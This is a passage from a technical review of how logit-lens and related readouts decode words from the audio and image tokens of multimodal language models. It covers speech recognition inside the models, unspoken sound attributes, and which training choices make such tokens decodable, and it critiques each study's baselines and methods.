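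These partial readings follow sound more closely than spelling. "White" begins with the sound of "why" and "Pakistan" with the sound of "pack", but neither begins with that spelling. The readings also change as more of the word arrives, which fits the low recall at a word's first position and the higher recall at its last.

Some readings stay wrong, such as "line" for "lime", which differ by a single nasal consonant. The 500-unit codebook may blur the two sounds, or the model may lack the context to choose between the words. Sternberg and colleagues describe these cases as exploratory and don't measure how often they occur. Their main scoring rule doesn't penalize a reading of "line" if "lime" appears anywhere else in the top ten, so recall is a poor measure of how often the wrong word ranks first.

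### Recordings of real speakers

Synthetic speech is unusually clean, so Sternberg and colleagues repeated the test on 2,100 recordings of people speaking, using the same top-ten rule. They took 300 recordings from each of seven collections, including audiobooks, speeches in the European Parliament, TED talks and spoken descriptions of photographs.

| Model | Current word, synthetic prompts | Current word, natural speech | Next word, natural speech |
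|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B | 61.9% | 71.7% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with more interleaved data | 49.0% | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.9% | 40.8% | 16.5% |

All three models score higher on natural speech. This may be because the recordings have longer sentences, which give the model more context than a five-word prompt does. Training may also have helped, since five of the seven collections are in the training mixture. The logit-lens results are not broken down by collection, but in the LatentLens results, SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B scores highest on the two collections outside the training data, so training on the same collections is unlikely to be the main explanation.

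The 71.7% for natural speech is harder to interpret than the 61.9% for synthetic prompts, because no control figures have been published for the logit lens on natural speech. Everyday speech is full of very common words, and a lens that often returned "the" and "and" would match many of them by chance. The controls for the synthetic prompts suggest that chance plays a small part, but those prompts have a different mix of words. All of the results are for English.

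### Models that take in continuous sound

As with LLaVA, a lens on Ultravox or Qwen2-Audio returns mostly text whatever the hidden states contain, so the only useful evidence is whether the words match the speech. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) applied the logit lens to nine layers of each model, using 1,000 recordings, and measured the share of top-ranked tokens that occur anywhere in the recording's transcript.

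| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 0.002 or less | 0.010 or less |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| 28 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 |

Ultravox scores 0.34 at layer 31, the last layer tested, and Qwen2-Audio peaks at 0.23 at layer 28. In both models the words become decodable in the late layers, much as they do at image tokens in LLaVA. In the interleaved models, text becomes less decodable before the output as the representations return to speech units. Ultravox has no speech units, and its score almost doubles between layers 28 and 31.

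The 0.34 can't be compared directly with the 37.2% of words that rank first in SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B, because the denominators differ. Sternberg and colleagues divide by the number of spoken words, which gives recall, and Billa divides by the number of decoded tokens, which gives precision. If the lens returned only one correct word for a long sentence, recall would be very low, but precision could be high or low depending on how many other tokens the lens returned.

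Billa's count is stricter in one respect, because it uses a single layer and only the top token. It is much looser about timing, because a decoded word counts as a hit at any position if the speaker says it at some point, even three seconds later. Billa gives no chance baseline. The near-zero scores in the early layers can't serve as one, because the lens may return rare fragments there and common words such as "the" in the later layers, and common words are almost certain to produce some matches by chance.

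Ultravox's late readings may include words the model predicted as well as words it transcribed. For a recording whose transcript contains "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens returned "the House of Commons in July". Billa calls this a paraphrase, but the speaker never said "in July", which is a plausible continuation of "House of Commons". Ultravox's frozen language model was trained on text to predict the next token, and its top layers may do the same at audio positions. If so, some of the 0.34 comes from words the model predicted correctly, not from words it was transcribing at that moment.

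The comparison between the two models is also uneven, because Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio, presumably including the written prompt. Billa describes Qwen2-Audio as receiving sound through cross-attention, a design that keeps the audio outside the language model's input sequence, so there are no audio positions to read. But Ògúnrèmí and colleagues describe a feed-forward connector, as in LLaVA. If they are right, the audio positions exist, and counting them separately could raise or lower the 0.23. Still, Billa reports that the text decoded from Qwen2-Audio is fragmented and mixes several languages, so at least part of the difference from Ultravox is probably real.

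### Words at the connector

The logit lens finds almost nothing in Qwen2-Audio at layer 0, but Ògúnrèmí and colleagues found recognisable words in the output of the model's connector, before any layer of the language model had processed it. They used the readout based on input word vectors and cosine similarity instead of the logit lens, and their rules for a match were much broader.

They tested Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal on 1,000 utterances in each of twelve languages: English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Yorùbá, Turkish, Dutch, Romanian, Thai, Korean, Tamil and Chinese. For every spoken word, they collected the nearest token at each position it covers and assigned the word to the first category that fitted:

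- **Transcription:** one of the tokens is the spoken word.
- **Translation:** one of the tokens is a translation of it.
- **Related meaning:** one of the tokens is close in meaning, according to a separate set of multilingual word vectors.
- **Transliteration:** the tokens, pronounced in order, contain about half or more of the word's sounds.

At most about half of the words fit any category, depending on the model and language. For the rest, the nearest tokens had no recognisable connection to the speech.

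In the paper's worked example, a French speaker says "il est mort à Osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday). The nearest token to "mort" is "died", which counts as a translation. "Mardi" decodes as "Sunday", the wrong day, which counts as a related meaning. "Osaka" decodes as "cal", which fits no category.

English dominates the nearest tokens even when the speech is in another language. In SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal, more than 90% of the nearest tokens are English. Qwen2-Audio also has many English tokens and a considerable number of Chinese ones. A test that counted only the spoken word as a match would therefore miss much of what this readout finds for speech in other languages.

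In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the English tokens often translate the speech, including speech in languages absent from the models' instruction tuning. When Ògúnrèmí and colleagues asked for a transcription, the models' output was sometimes a translation too, such as "no longer works" for "ne marche plus". In Phi-4-Multimodal, the tokens more often sound like the speech. The Italian word "desiderio" gives "desider", "ir" and "io" among others, and the French "mari" (husband) gives "mixtures", "aris" and "ari".

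Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder explains the difference. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, an encoder trained both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English. Phi-4-Multimodal uses an encoder trained only to transcribe. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in their connectors, language models and training data, so changing only the encoder would be a better test.

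The transliteration category needs particular caution. At 40 milliseconds per position, Qwen2-Audio produces many tokens for each word, and with nine tokens to choose from, it isn't hard to find half of a short word's sounds in the right order. In the paper's example, "vivez" is accepted because two sounds out of four match. More positions also make a match more likely in the other categories, since one matching token is enough. SALMONN has only one or two positions for a typical word, which may partly explain why exact transcriptions are rarer there than in Qwen2-Audio.

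Even so, the connector results show that some word recognition can be finished before the language model starts. This is expected with Whisper, which is a complete speech recogniser. A model without a speech encoder has to recognise words in its own layers. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. and colleagues, 2026) studied one such model, Gemma-4-12B. Linear probes identified individual speech sounds best at layer 11 of 48 and did worse in later layers, but the study did not look for words.

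### The user's next word in a listening model

Full-duplex models can listen and speak at the same time. One of these, PersonaPlex, takes in a little of the user's audio roughly every 80 milliseconds and produces a text token and some audio tokens. While the user is talking, its text output is mostly padding, a token that stands for nothing. Any words a lens finds in the intermediate layers at that time are therefore not the words the model is about to output.

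Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex while it listened to synthesised questions. One question asks the model to compare renewable energy sources and "explain their pros and cons in daily use". The published readings run ahead of the speaker:

| User is saying | Words from the intermediate layers | User's next word |
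|---|---|---|
| explain | why, how, personal | their |
| their | own, pro | pros |
| pros | and | and |
| and | con, cons | cons |

In a question about tap water, the lens returns "water" around "tap", and "drink" around the "to" of "safe to drink". The incorrect words it returns also make sense as English, since "why" and "how" often follow "explain", and "own" often follows "their".

This resembles the next-word readings in the interleaved models, but PersonaPlex has a separate text channel for its own speech, and the lens returns words from the user's sentence. Once PersonaPlex starts to answer, the readings follow its own output instead. However, Chang and colleagues chose these readings as illustrations, and "pros and cons" is a set phrase that almost any language model could complete. They don't report how often the lens returns the user's next word, so we can't compare these readings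 with the 23.9% for SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B.

They did measure the probability that the lens gives to the next piece of the user's audio, across 100 recordings. In the intermediate layers, this probability stays high while the user speaks and drops quickly afterwards. In the final layers, it is low even while the model listens, because those layers have to produce the model's own tokens, which are mostly silence at that point. This is stronger evidence that the hidden states anticipate the user, but it only shows that they anticipate the sound, not the words.

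When the user interrupts PersonaPlex, the probability of the user's next sound takes seven or eight steps, or about 0.6 seconds, to recover. Chang and colleagues also tested short questions whose first word carries the meaning, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex named the subject in 74% of its replies when it had been silent beforehand, and in 40% when the question interrupted it. The delay in the hidden states is consistent with PersonaPlex missing the first word, but counting how often the lens returns "submarine" in each condition would test that connection more directly.

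## Can sound sources, emotion and other unspoken audio content be decoded as words?

A transcript shows which words a lens should find in speech, but a recording of a lion's roar doesn't include the word "lion", and an angry speaker may never say "angry". If the lens returns such a word, the model must have linked the sound to it. Researchers have looked for these words at the audio positions and at the end of a written question about the recording, where the model is about to answer.

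### Attributes at the end of a question

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tracked the speaker's gender, the language, the speaker's emotion and the animal making a sound. It used 500 recordings for each of these four attributes and tested Qwen-Audio-Chat, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct and DeSTA2, which also receives a transcript of any speech. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's gender is", and the study applied the logit lens at "is", where the next token should be the answer.

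At each layer, they compared only the probabilities of the possible labels. If the lens gives "male" a probability of 0.0004 and "female" 0.0001, the reading is "male", even if thousands of other words rank higher. The layer's information score is the share of recordings for which the correct label is the most probable of the possible labels, and at the last layer this equals the model's accuracy. A high score shows that the hidden state usually favours the correct label over the others, but that label may not be among the lens's top words.

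Yang and colleagues calculated a "critical layer" to summarise where an attribute becomes readable. It is the average layer number, weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds 1.2 times chance. The table gives the accuracy followed by the critical layer, averaged over three prompt wordings.

| Attribute | Chance | DeSTA2 | Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen2-Audio-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 85.0%, layer 24 | 67.5%, layer 26 | 86.2%, layer 24 |
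| Language | 12.5% | 91.5%, layer 26 | 88.7%, layer 28 | 90.5%, layer 29 |
| Emotion | 20% | 33.5%, layer 29 | 43.2%, layer 31 | 64.4%, layer 30 |
| Animal | 11.1% | 18.7%, layer 28 | 68.2%, layer 29 | 88.8%, layer 28 |

Scores generally rise with depth, but with sharp drops and recoveries. In the two Qwen models, gender is instead most readable in the middle-to-late layers and becomes less readable after that.

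Yang and colleagues also separated the recordings that the model labelled correctly from those it got wrong. The score rises with depth in the correct group, but in the wrong group it peaks at some layer and then falls sharply. They conclude that later layers sometimes degrade information that earlier layers had encoded. Part of this pattern follows from how they divided the recordings, because the score at the last layer has to be 100% for the correct group and 0% for the wrong group. A layer that chose between "male" and "female" at random would score about 50% in both groups, so the wrong group's score would have to fall even if that layer encoded nothing relevant. The peak is therefore evidence that the model lost information only if it is well above chance.

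They also found that attributes with earlier critical layers tend to have higher accuracy. The correlation is −0.75 for DeSTA2, but for the two Qwen models it is statistically significant only when gender is excluded. Each correlation rests on at most 12 points (four attributes times three prompts). The way critical layers are calculated may also contribute to the correlation, since a poorly recognised attribute may exceed the threshold only in the last few layers and so have a late critical layer.

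In another experiment, Yang and colleagues stopped the word "is" from attending to the audio, leaving it only the earlier text to draw on. In most cases the scores fell markedly. The word "gender" just before "is" therefore doesn't hold enough information for the answer, and the model draws on the audio again when it responds. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes AudioLens as an observational method that can show only correlations. This is fair for the layer scores but not for the masking experiment, which changes what the model can attend to and measures the effect.

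Finally, they took the hidden state from the layer that was most informative when the model answered incorrectly and added it to the hidden state five layers later. This raised DeSTA2's accuracy on animals by a relative 16.3%. Its average accuracy on animals was 18.7%, so the gain is probably about three percentage points.

### The same words in a different voice

If a lens decodes "angry" from a recording, the word could come from what the speaker says rather than the tone of voice. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, asked models to describe the tone of sentences that actors had recorded in seven styles. For "Go to hell!", Qwen2-Audio answered "angry" or "disgusted" for six of the seven styles. An experiment therefore has to keep the words fixed to show that a lens decodes emotion from the tone of voice.

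Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested this with recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions. At the answer position, they compared the lens's scores for the competing labels, such as "question" and "statement". They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question gets a higher "question" score than a randomly chosen statement. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

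They tested four models on three collections, leaving out one combination because the model had trained on the recordings. In eight of the remaining eleven combinations, the AUC at the best layer was between 0.81 and 1.00. In the other three, all involving emotion, it was between 0.56 and 0.63. Two of these weak results came from Phi-4-Multimodal, whose speech encoder had already lost much of the emotional contrast.

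These results show that information about the voice reaches the answer position in a form the model's own vocabulary can separate. But a high AUC doesn't guarantee a correct answer. DeSTA2.5-Audio's hidden states separate questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answers "statement" for every clip unless the prompt describes the intonation in words.

### Names for sounds at the audio positions

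By the end of a question, the prompt has specified which attribute the model should report. The audio positions usually come before the question, so a word decoded at an audio position is more comparable to one decoded at an image patch.

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) took the top token at every audio position of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B while it processed short videos. Meaningful words appeared mainly in the last five layers. Words for sources, such as "drill", "engine", "horse" and "keyboard", were more consistent than words for actions, such as "drilling" or "neighing", and descriptions such as "rock music" were rare. Single-token readings may favour short common nouns.

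Selvakumar and colleagues replaced the soundtrack in half of their 500 videos with one that didn't match the picture, so the model could hardly infer the sounds from the picture. On these videos, a language model judge scored the model's captions 23% for their account of the sound, and the words decoded from the audio positions 61.4%. The decoded words also scored higher in two other models. Captions scored 22.1% and decoded words 75.4% for MiniCPM-o 2.6, compared with 34.1% and 59.9% for VideoLLaMA 2.1.

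The gap probably overstates how much the captions leave out. Selvakumar and colleagues describe the score for decoded words as a measure of recall, so a long list can score well if it includes the right words. The judge's instructions for captions also penalise invented sounds. Scoring the decoded words against a different video's soundtrack would show how much of the 61.4% comes from the length of the list, but they don't report such a test.

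### The best rank among about a thousand

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* They applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, whose text component has 48 layers, using 140 multiple-choice questions about 83 recordings of sounds and 57 of speech.

For each answer option, Fan and colleagues ranked the option's first token among all 152,064 vocabulary items at every audio position in layers 17 to 38. They kept only each option's best rank, and the option with the best rank overall became the lens's choice. They chose this range of layers, which they call the workspace band, in advance. They based it on work by Gurnee and colleagues on text models, which reported that verbalisable concepts concentrate at about 35–80% of a model's depth.

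A recording has about 48 audio positions on average, so over 22 layers each word is ranked roughly 1,050 times. If these ranks were random and independent, a word's best rank would typically be around 100, so a high best rank alone means little. Neighbouring positions and layers have similar hidden states, so far fewer of the ranks are independent, though it is hard to say how many. It is more practical to measure the baseline with another sound.

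Fan and colleagues kept the question and options the same but replaced the recording with a different one from the same category, or with silence. The table shows how often the lens chose the correct option, measured as balanced accuracy to correct for how unevenly the correct answers were placed among the options. Chance is 25%.

| Layers | Real clip | Different clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
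| Early (before 17) | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle (17 to 38) | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late (after 38) | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

In the middle layers, the real clip scores 18.2 points higher than silence and 7.8 points higher than the different clip. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.00005 and p = 0.015). The comparison with the different clip is fairer because silence produces fewer audio positions, and so fewer chances of a good rank. The sound affects which word the lens favours, but the 7.8-point difference amounts to about 11 of the 140 questions.

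Fan and colleagues attribute the 38% for silence in the early layers to a "text prior" from the printed options. That can't be literally true, because the audio comes before the question in their set-up and the causal mask stops the audio tokens from attending to the options. More likely, some words rank higher than others whatever the sound, and the correct options tend to be such words. Comparing recordings controls for this too, so the conclusion that the sound has an effect still holds.

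The case for the middle layers is weaker. Fan and colleagues single them out because the reading from silence falls to chance only in those layers. But the real clip's advantage over the different clip is smallest there (7.8 points, compared with 9.2 in the early layers and 22.6 in the late ones). On that comparison, the sound is easiest to read in the late layers, as Selvakumar and colleagues also found in Qwen2.5-Omni.

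The correct option also rarely has to rank near the top of the vocabulary to beat the other three. Its median rank was 2,297 with the real clip, 5,040 with a different clip and 26,241 with silence. If these are the same best ranks, the answer never entered the top two thousand words in the middle layers for half of the questions. For a typical clip, the lens seems to detect a preference among the four options without producing a word that a person could read.

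Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with silence on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and again found a small gap in the early layers and a large one in the middle layers. This model is simpler than Qwen3-Omni, which is a mixture-of-experts model and sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Peng and Nuchged avoided mixture-of-experts models, arguing that they break the assumption of a single residual stream. That objection seems weak because the selected networks still add their outputs to one running sum, and weaker still because the same pattern appeared in a model without experts. Both models come from the Qwen family, though.

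### Placebo words, empty positions and Chinese

The clearest readings come from examples that Fan and colleagues selected. A roar is decoded as "lions", a train as "rail", and birdsong and the crack of a whip as the Chinese words for "birds" and "whip". Each word ranks first in at least one middle layer. These sounds can evoke the words without anyone saying them, so they are better examples of unspoken content than those from recorded speech.

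To check that the lens doesn't return arbitrary words, Fan and colleagues searched ten clips for ten unrelated words, including "banana", "planet" and "umbrella". These placebo words filled 0.12% of the cells in the middle layers, where a cell is one position in one layer, while the correct concept filled between 1% and 34%. The difference is large for most clips, but "trumpet" filled 1.3% of the cells for the whip, which is within the range for correct concepts. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a real resemblance between the two sounds. In a clip with 1,050 cells, 0.12% is about one cell, so a placebo word could still register in a method that keeps only the best cell. Plausible wrong answers, such as "tiger" for the roar, would have been a harder test.

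The right word appears at only 4–30% of audio positions, for example at 5 of 34 in a clip about the Kennedy assassination. Fan and colleagues say that a randomly chosen position often reads as noise, so they use the word's best rank across positions instead of the average.

Many of the words aren't English, although the recordings and prompts are. Across 863,770 cells from 948 clips, 52.6% of the top readings that were real words were English and 38.5% were Chinese. Chinese tokens might be frequent in the lens's output regardless of the sound, so Fan and colleagues compared clips with and without music. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first somewhere in 30% of the music clips and 6% of the others. Chinese words for "bird" were between 9 and 20 times as common on birdsong as elsewhere.

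This shows that some Chinese readings depend on the sound, but not that most of the 38.5% do. Selvakumar and colleagues also found Chinese words, such as those for "horse" and "door", in Qwen2.5-Omni but none in MiniCPM-o or VideoLLaMA. They suggest that Qwen's training data explain the difference.

### Did the model infer "Nixon" or hear "Watergate"?

Fan and colleagues' most prominent example is a clip containing the question of which president was forced to resign. "Water" and "gate" rank first at neighbouring audio positions, and "scandal" ranks first from the earliest layers. "President" and "Nixon" also rank first, mostly in deeper layers. When asked to transcribe the clip, the model produced only "The ote". Its free description mentioned a president, a politician and a senator, but not Watergate or Nixon. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model inferred the scandal and Nixon from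 the sound without having heard the words.

They also acknowledge the main weakness of this conclusion, which is that a failed transcription does not prove that nobody said the words. Several details suggest that someone may have said them. If someone said "Watergate", which is not a single token in this vocabulary, a lens would probably return "water" followed by "gate". The interleaved speech models gave similar pieces, such as "tea" and "teach" for "teacher". There is no obvious reason why an inferred concept would appear in syllable order. The early appearance of "scandal" is also consistent with the audio encoder having already recognised the word, although Fan and colleagues warn that early readings are noisy.

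They treat the transcription and the description as two independent ways of turning sound into text. But the same model produces both, and Selvakumar and colleagues found that such models often omit sounds that a lens can decode. The source of the clips also matters. *MMAU* (2024), a benchmark covering speech, sounds and music, includes questions about information in the recording as well as questions that require reasoning. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, the answer is "kidney", which the speaker says in the recording.

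A time-stamped transcript by a human listener would settle most of this. If the speaker says "Watergate" but not "Nixon", the model could still be inferring "Nixon", much as it might infer "London" from a spoken question about the capital of the United Kingdom. But that inference would be one step from a word in the recording rather than a chain of reasoning built from sound alone.

Fan and colleagues are more cautious about the Kennedy clip. The model transcribes "the assassination of President John F.", so they don't count "assassination" or "president" as inferred. They do count "Kennedy", which appears in the last layers, but a text model would predict that word from "President John F." alone. The answer to the question, "Dallas", appears only in readings at the text positions.

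### Hearing a clip and reading its caption

If the lens finds more than words at the audio positions, its readings should change when a written description replaces the clip. Fan and colleagues gave the model each recording once as sound and once as a caption the model had written with no mention of emotion. For the roar, the audio run gives "lion" and the caption run gives "wolf". In another clip, the lens reads "priest" from the sound, where the caption has only "father".

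They then examined 27 clips on which the two runs disagreed. The speaker's correct role appeared in the audio readings for 24 clips (88.9%) and in the caption readings for 19 (70.4%). Even in the most favorable case, where the audio readings had the role in all 19 of those clips and five more, an exact two-sided test would give p = 0.06. Choosing clips on which the runs disagree also makes a difference more likely.

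For emotion, 33 of the 39 words that the lens decoded from the sound were missing from the caption readings. The captions left out emotion by design, so this is weak evidence of how well the lens decodes emotion from a voice. Fan and colleagues ran the waveform swap on the 140 questions, not on the emotion clips.

Other studies, using linear probes, disagree about how many layers emotion and style remain readable for at the audio positions. These probes learn from labelled examples, so they can find information that no word describes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, found age, gender and emotion easy to read in layers 0 to 6 of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, but accuracy then fell almost to chance by the last of the 28 layers. Koduru and colleagues found that accuracy for speaking style fell only from about 81% to 74%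 in Qwen2.5-Omni, with chance at 14.3%, and stayed at 78–80% throughout Qwen2-Audio.

The disagreement is surprising because the two studies use the same model and both average the hidden states over the whole recording. The recordings may explain some of it, since Koduru and colleagues' seven styles include whispering and laughing, which sound very different from ordinary speech. Koduru and colleagues also standardised the features before training the probe, which can matter if a few dimensions have very large values. In Gemma-4-12B, Rahul and colleagues found that the speaker's identity became less readable in the deeper layers, while gender and pitch stayed more readable.

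If the steep decline is right, an emotion word in the middle layers of a Qwen model would have to come from the speaker's words or from a voice signal that is already weakening. But those layers would still hold plenty of information about the voice if Koduru and colleagues are right. Running the lens at the audio positions on Peng and Nuchged's recordings, with the words fixed and only the voice changing, would show whether the lens decodes that information as a word.

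## What in training makes these tokens decodable?

Every logit-lens reading at an image or audio position applies the unembedding matrix where training never set the decoded word as a target. Yet the matrix often gives a high score to the name of the object shown or the word being spoken.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Preserving Localized Patch Semantics in VLMs*, state the puzzle for images as an equation. Let E be the next-token error on the answer and h(s, L) the hidden state at image position s after the last layer L. Then:

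∂E / ∂h(s, L) = 0

Training therefore sends no correction to this hidden state. Corrections can reach the previous layer's state through attention, but Esmaeilkhani and Latecki show that the attention weights from the answer positions to s limit the size of these corrections. If those weights are very small, the patch gets almost no correction this way.

### Three explanations

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so image positions pass through feed-forward steps that were trained on text. Sternberg and colleagues cite work by Geva and colleagues, who say these steps build predictions by promoting concepts in the vocabulary. If a patch showing a horse activates the neurons that usually respond to text about horses, those neurons add the same vectors as they would in a sentence, and the score for "horse" rises.

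Schwettmann and colleagues' multimodal neurons support this explanation. They connected an image encoder trained without text to a frozen text-only transformer through a linear layer. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), the neurons they found in the deeper layers respond consistently to particular visual concepts and affect the model's captions. If shared weights are the main cause, words should appear mostly in deeper layers, even in a language model never trained on images.

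Another explanation emphasizes how the connector learns. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) trained an image encoder by backpropagating the captioning error through a language model whose weights stayed fixed. The encoder had to find inputs that made the model write the right caption. For a photo of a horse, one good solution would be vectors that resemble the model's states for text about horses. *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (2024) similarly found that, when the language model is frozen, the connector adapts to use knowledge already in the language model's weights. This explanation predicts that word-like states appear first where the connector's output enters the language model, and that they depend on what the training task requires the model to write.

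Both explanations assume a language model already pretrained on text. A third possibility is that this pretraining alone is enough, because it organises the hidden states so thoroughly around words that the states for any later kind of input end up near those for words. If so, the type of multimodal training should matter little, but few image or speech tokens should decode to words in a model trained from random weights.

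### Changing one part of image training at a time

Krojer and colleagues tested several training choices on the language model OLMo-7B paired with a CLIP encoder. In the standard version, only a three-layer connector is trained, on captions averaging 167 words. They scored each version with LatentLens, which compares image tokens with stored hidden states of words in sentences, and averaged the scores over the layers. The standard version scored 72.3%. The last column shows how many of the five nearest tokens, on average, matched the standard version's.

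| Change to training | Change in interpretable tokens | Nearest tokens shared, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 points | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Single-sentence captions | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Location task, language model frozen | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Location task, language model also trained | −30.2 | 0.0 |

A single-matrix connector works as well as a three-layer one, so the word-like states don't depend on a complicated mapping between the encoder and the language model. Switching connectors changes the nearest tokens only slightly more than changing the random seed, which by itself replaces half of them.

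The smaller differences are hard to interpret. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the standard connector, its score fell from 75.1% halfway through training to 71.3% at the end, a difference of 3.8 points. The 2.5-point loss from shorter captions is smaller than that, and the 5.5-point gain from training the language model is not much larger. Still, that gain counts against the concern that a language model trained on images would develop a separate visual code that no longer resembles text.

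The location task has a much larger effect. The model learns to answer questions such as "Where is the dog?" with "top" or "bottom". With a frozen language model, only about 38% of the image tokens are then interpretable, and their words are mostly generic, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". None of the nearest tokens match those of the caption-trained model. The language model has the same text-trained weights in both cases, so those weights alone can't be enough to make image tokens interpretable.

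Krojer and colleagues conclude that readable image tokens require a language-based task, but the location task's answers, "top" and "bottom", are words too. That task also differs from captioning in answer length, since the model chooses between two words instead of writing a detailed description. Training a model to name the main object in one word would help show which difference is responsible, because the answer would still be short but would depend on the object's identity.

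An experiment that Krojer and colleagues abandoned suggests that a naming task may not be enough to make these tokens decodable. They trained models on mosaics of coloured squares, with the colours listed in order as the target text. Every patch had an obvious word, but the input word vectors nearest to the patches belonged to colour words less often than they had hoped, and readable matches were rarer than on natural photographs. They describe these results only informally, and they didn't use LatentLens as the readout, so the results can't be compared with the 72.3%. The experiment does show that a model can learn from a task that requires a word for each patch without its connector producing that word's vector.

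The image encoder's training is another possible source of the words. CLIP learns from captions, so its vectors might be close to language before they reach the connector. Krojer and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. When it was combined with Llama-3-8B, 77.4% of tokens were interpretable, compared with 62.3% for SigLIP, which does learn from text. A high percentage of tokens can therefore be interpretable even when the encoder wasn't trained on text.

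That score can hide a loss of detail, though. Captions from the three DINOv2 models scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, while those from the CLIP and SigLIP models scored 6.6 to 7.1. On pictures of printed text, the CLIP-based OLMo model's image tokens match the printed words, but the words nearest to a DINOv2 model's image tokens are generic ones such as "screenshot".

### When the words appear during training

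Krojer and colleagues also saved the connector at several points during training. The language model was frozen, so any change in its deeper layers must come from the vectors it receives.

| Training step | Image-caption examples | Interpretable, layers 0–1 | Interpretable, layers 2–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% |
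| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71.0% | 71.4% |

At step 100, about 12% of tokens count as interpretable, which Krojer and colleagues describe as near random. By step 1,000, most tokens in the first two layers resemble relevant words, but very few do in later layers. This fits the connector explanation, because word-like states appear first where the connector's output enters the model. It also contradicts a simple version of the shared-weights explanation, in which the text-trained layers make any usable input more word-like. At this step, those layers instead turn mostly word-like vectors into vectors that no longer resemble relevant words.

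The size of the vectors might explain why this changes later. The longer a vector is, the less a given addition from a layer changes its direction. In the finished models, image token vectors are often ten to a hundred times longer than text token vectors. They also tend to keep their direction, and their cosine similarity to the input vectors is often above 0.8 through the middle layers. If the connector produces shorter vectors early in training, the frozen layers would change their direction more. Measuring the vectors' lengths at step 1,000 would test this.

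The connector seems to supply much of what LatentLens finds, but this doesn't explain why the unembedding matrix can decode image tokens. In the same OLMo models, the logit lens makes fewer than 25% of image tokens interpretable in the lower layers and 60–80% at layers 24 and 30. The late layers must therefore change the image tokens so that the unembedding matrix can decode them, presumably through the same weights that prepare the next token in text.

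The earlier reading of "potato" for "couch" comes from an image of printed text, and at other patches the logit lens returns the word that actually comes next in the picture. This hints that the late layers treat an image patch like a word in a sentence. That can't be the full explanation, because the lens also returns names for objects in photographs, and Shi found that words printed elsewhere in an image rarely appear at a patch in Qwen3-VL.

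The late change also doesn't happen with every pair of models. When Llama-3 is paired with SigLIP or DINOv2, the logit lens finds few interpretable tokens even in the late layers, although the training recipe is the same. The training ablations can't show which property of the pair matters, because Krojer and colleagues scored them only with LatentLens.

### Text pretraining and interleaving in speech models

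Interleaved speech models have no connector, so they allow a different test. Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B that differed in starting weights and data mixture. The table shows how often the logit lens found the word being spoken, counted as before.

| Starting weights | Training data | In the top 1 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-pretrained | speech only | 0.0% | 0.16% |
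| Text-pretrained | speech and text, separate | 0.16% | 3.75% |
| Text-pretrained | one-third interleaved | 32.7% | 48.8% |
| Text-pretrained | two-thirds interleaved | 27.3% | 49.1% |
| Text-pretrained | five-sixths interleaved | 0.0% | 2.66% |
| Random | speech and text, separate | 0.0% | 5.78% |
| Random | one-third interleaved | 0.0% | 2.19% |

Two of the models reach about 49% in the top ten, and none of the others reaches 6%. Differences among the low scores mean little, because the percentages are all consistent with a test set of 640 words, in which case 2.19% is 14 words and 3.75% is 24. The two high scores are less precise than they look, because SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B, the published model with the same starting weights and share of interleaved data, scores 61.9%.

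The lens finds almost no spoken words in the second row's model, even though that model has text-pretrained weights, continues to train on text, and processes speech through the same layers and vocabulary as text. Neither shared weights nor text pretraining is therefore enough to make speech tokens decodable. Replacing one-third of the training data with interleaved sequences raises the score thirteenfold.

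Interleaving also encourages the model to connect speech and text tokens, because it has to predict written words from the speech before them. The speech stretches average about ten words and cover 30% of each sequence. Each word appears as either speech or text, so there are no matched pairs to copy. As in LLaVA, the useful training signal comes from errors in the predicted text.

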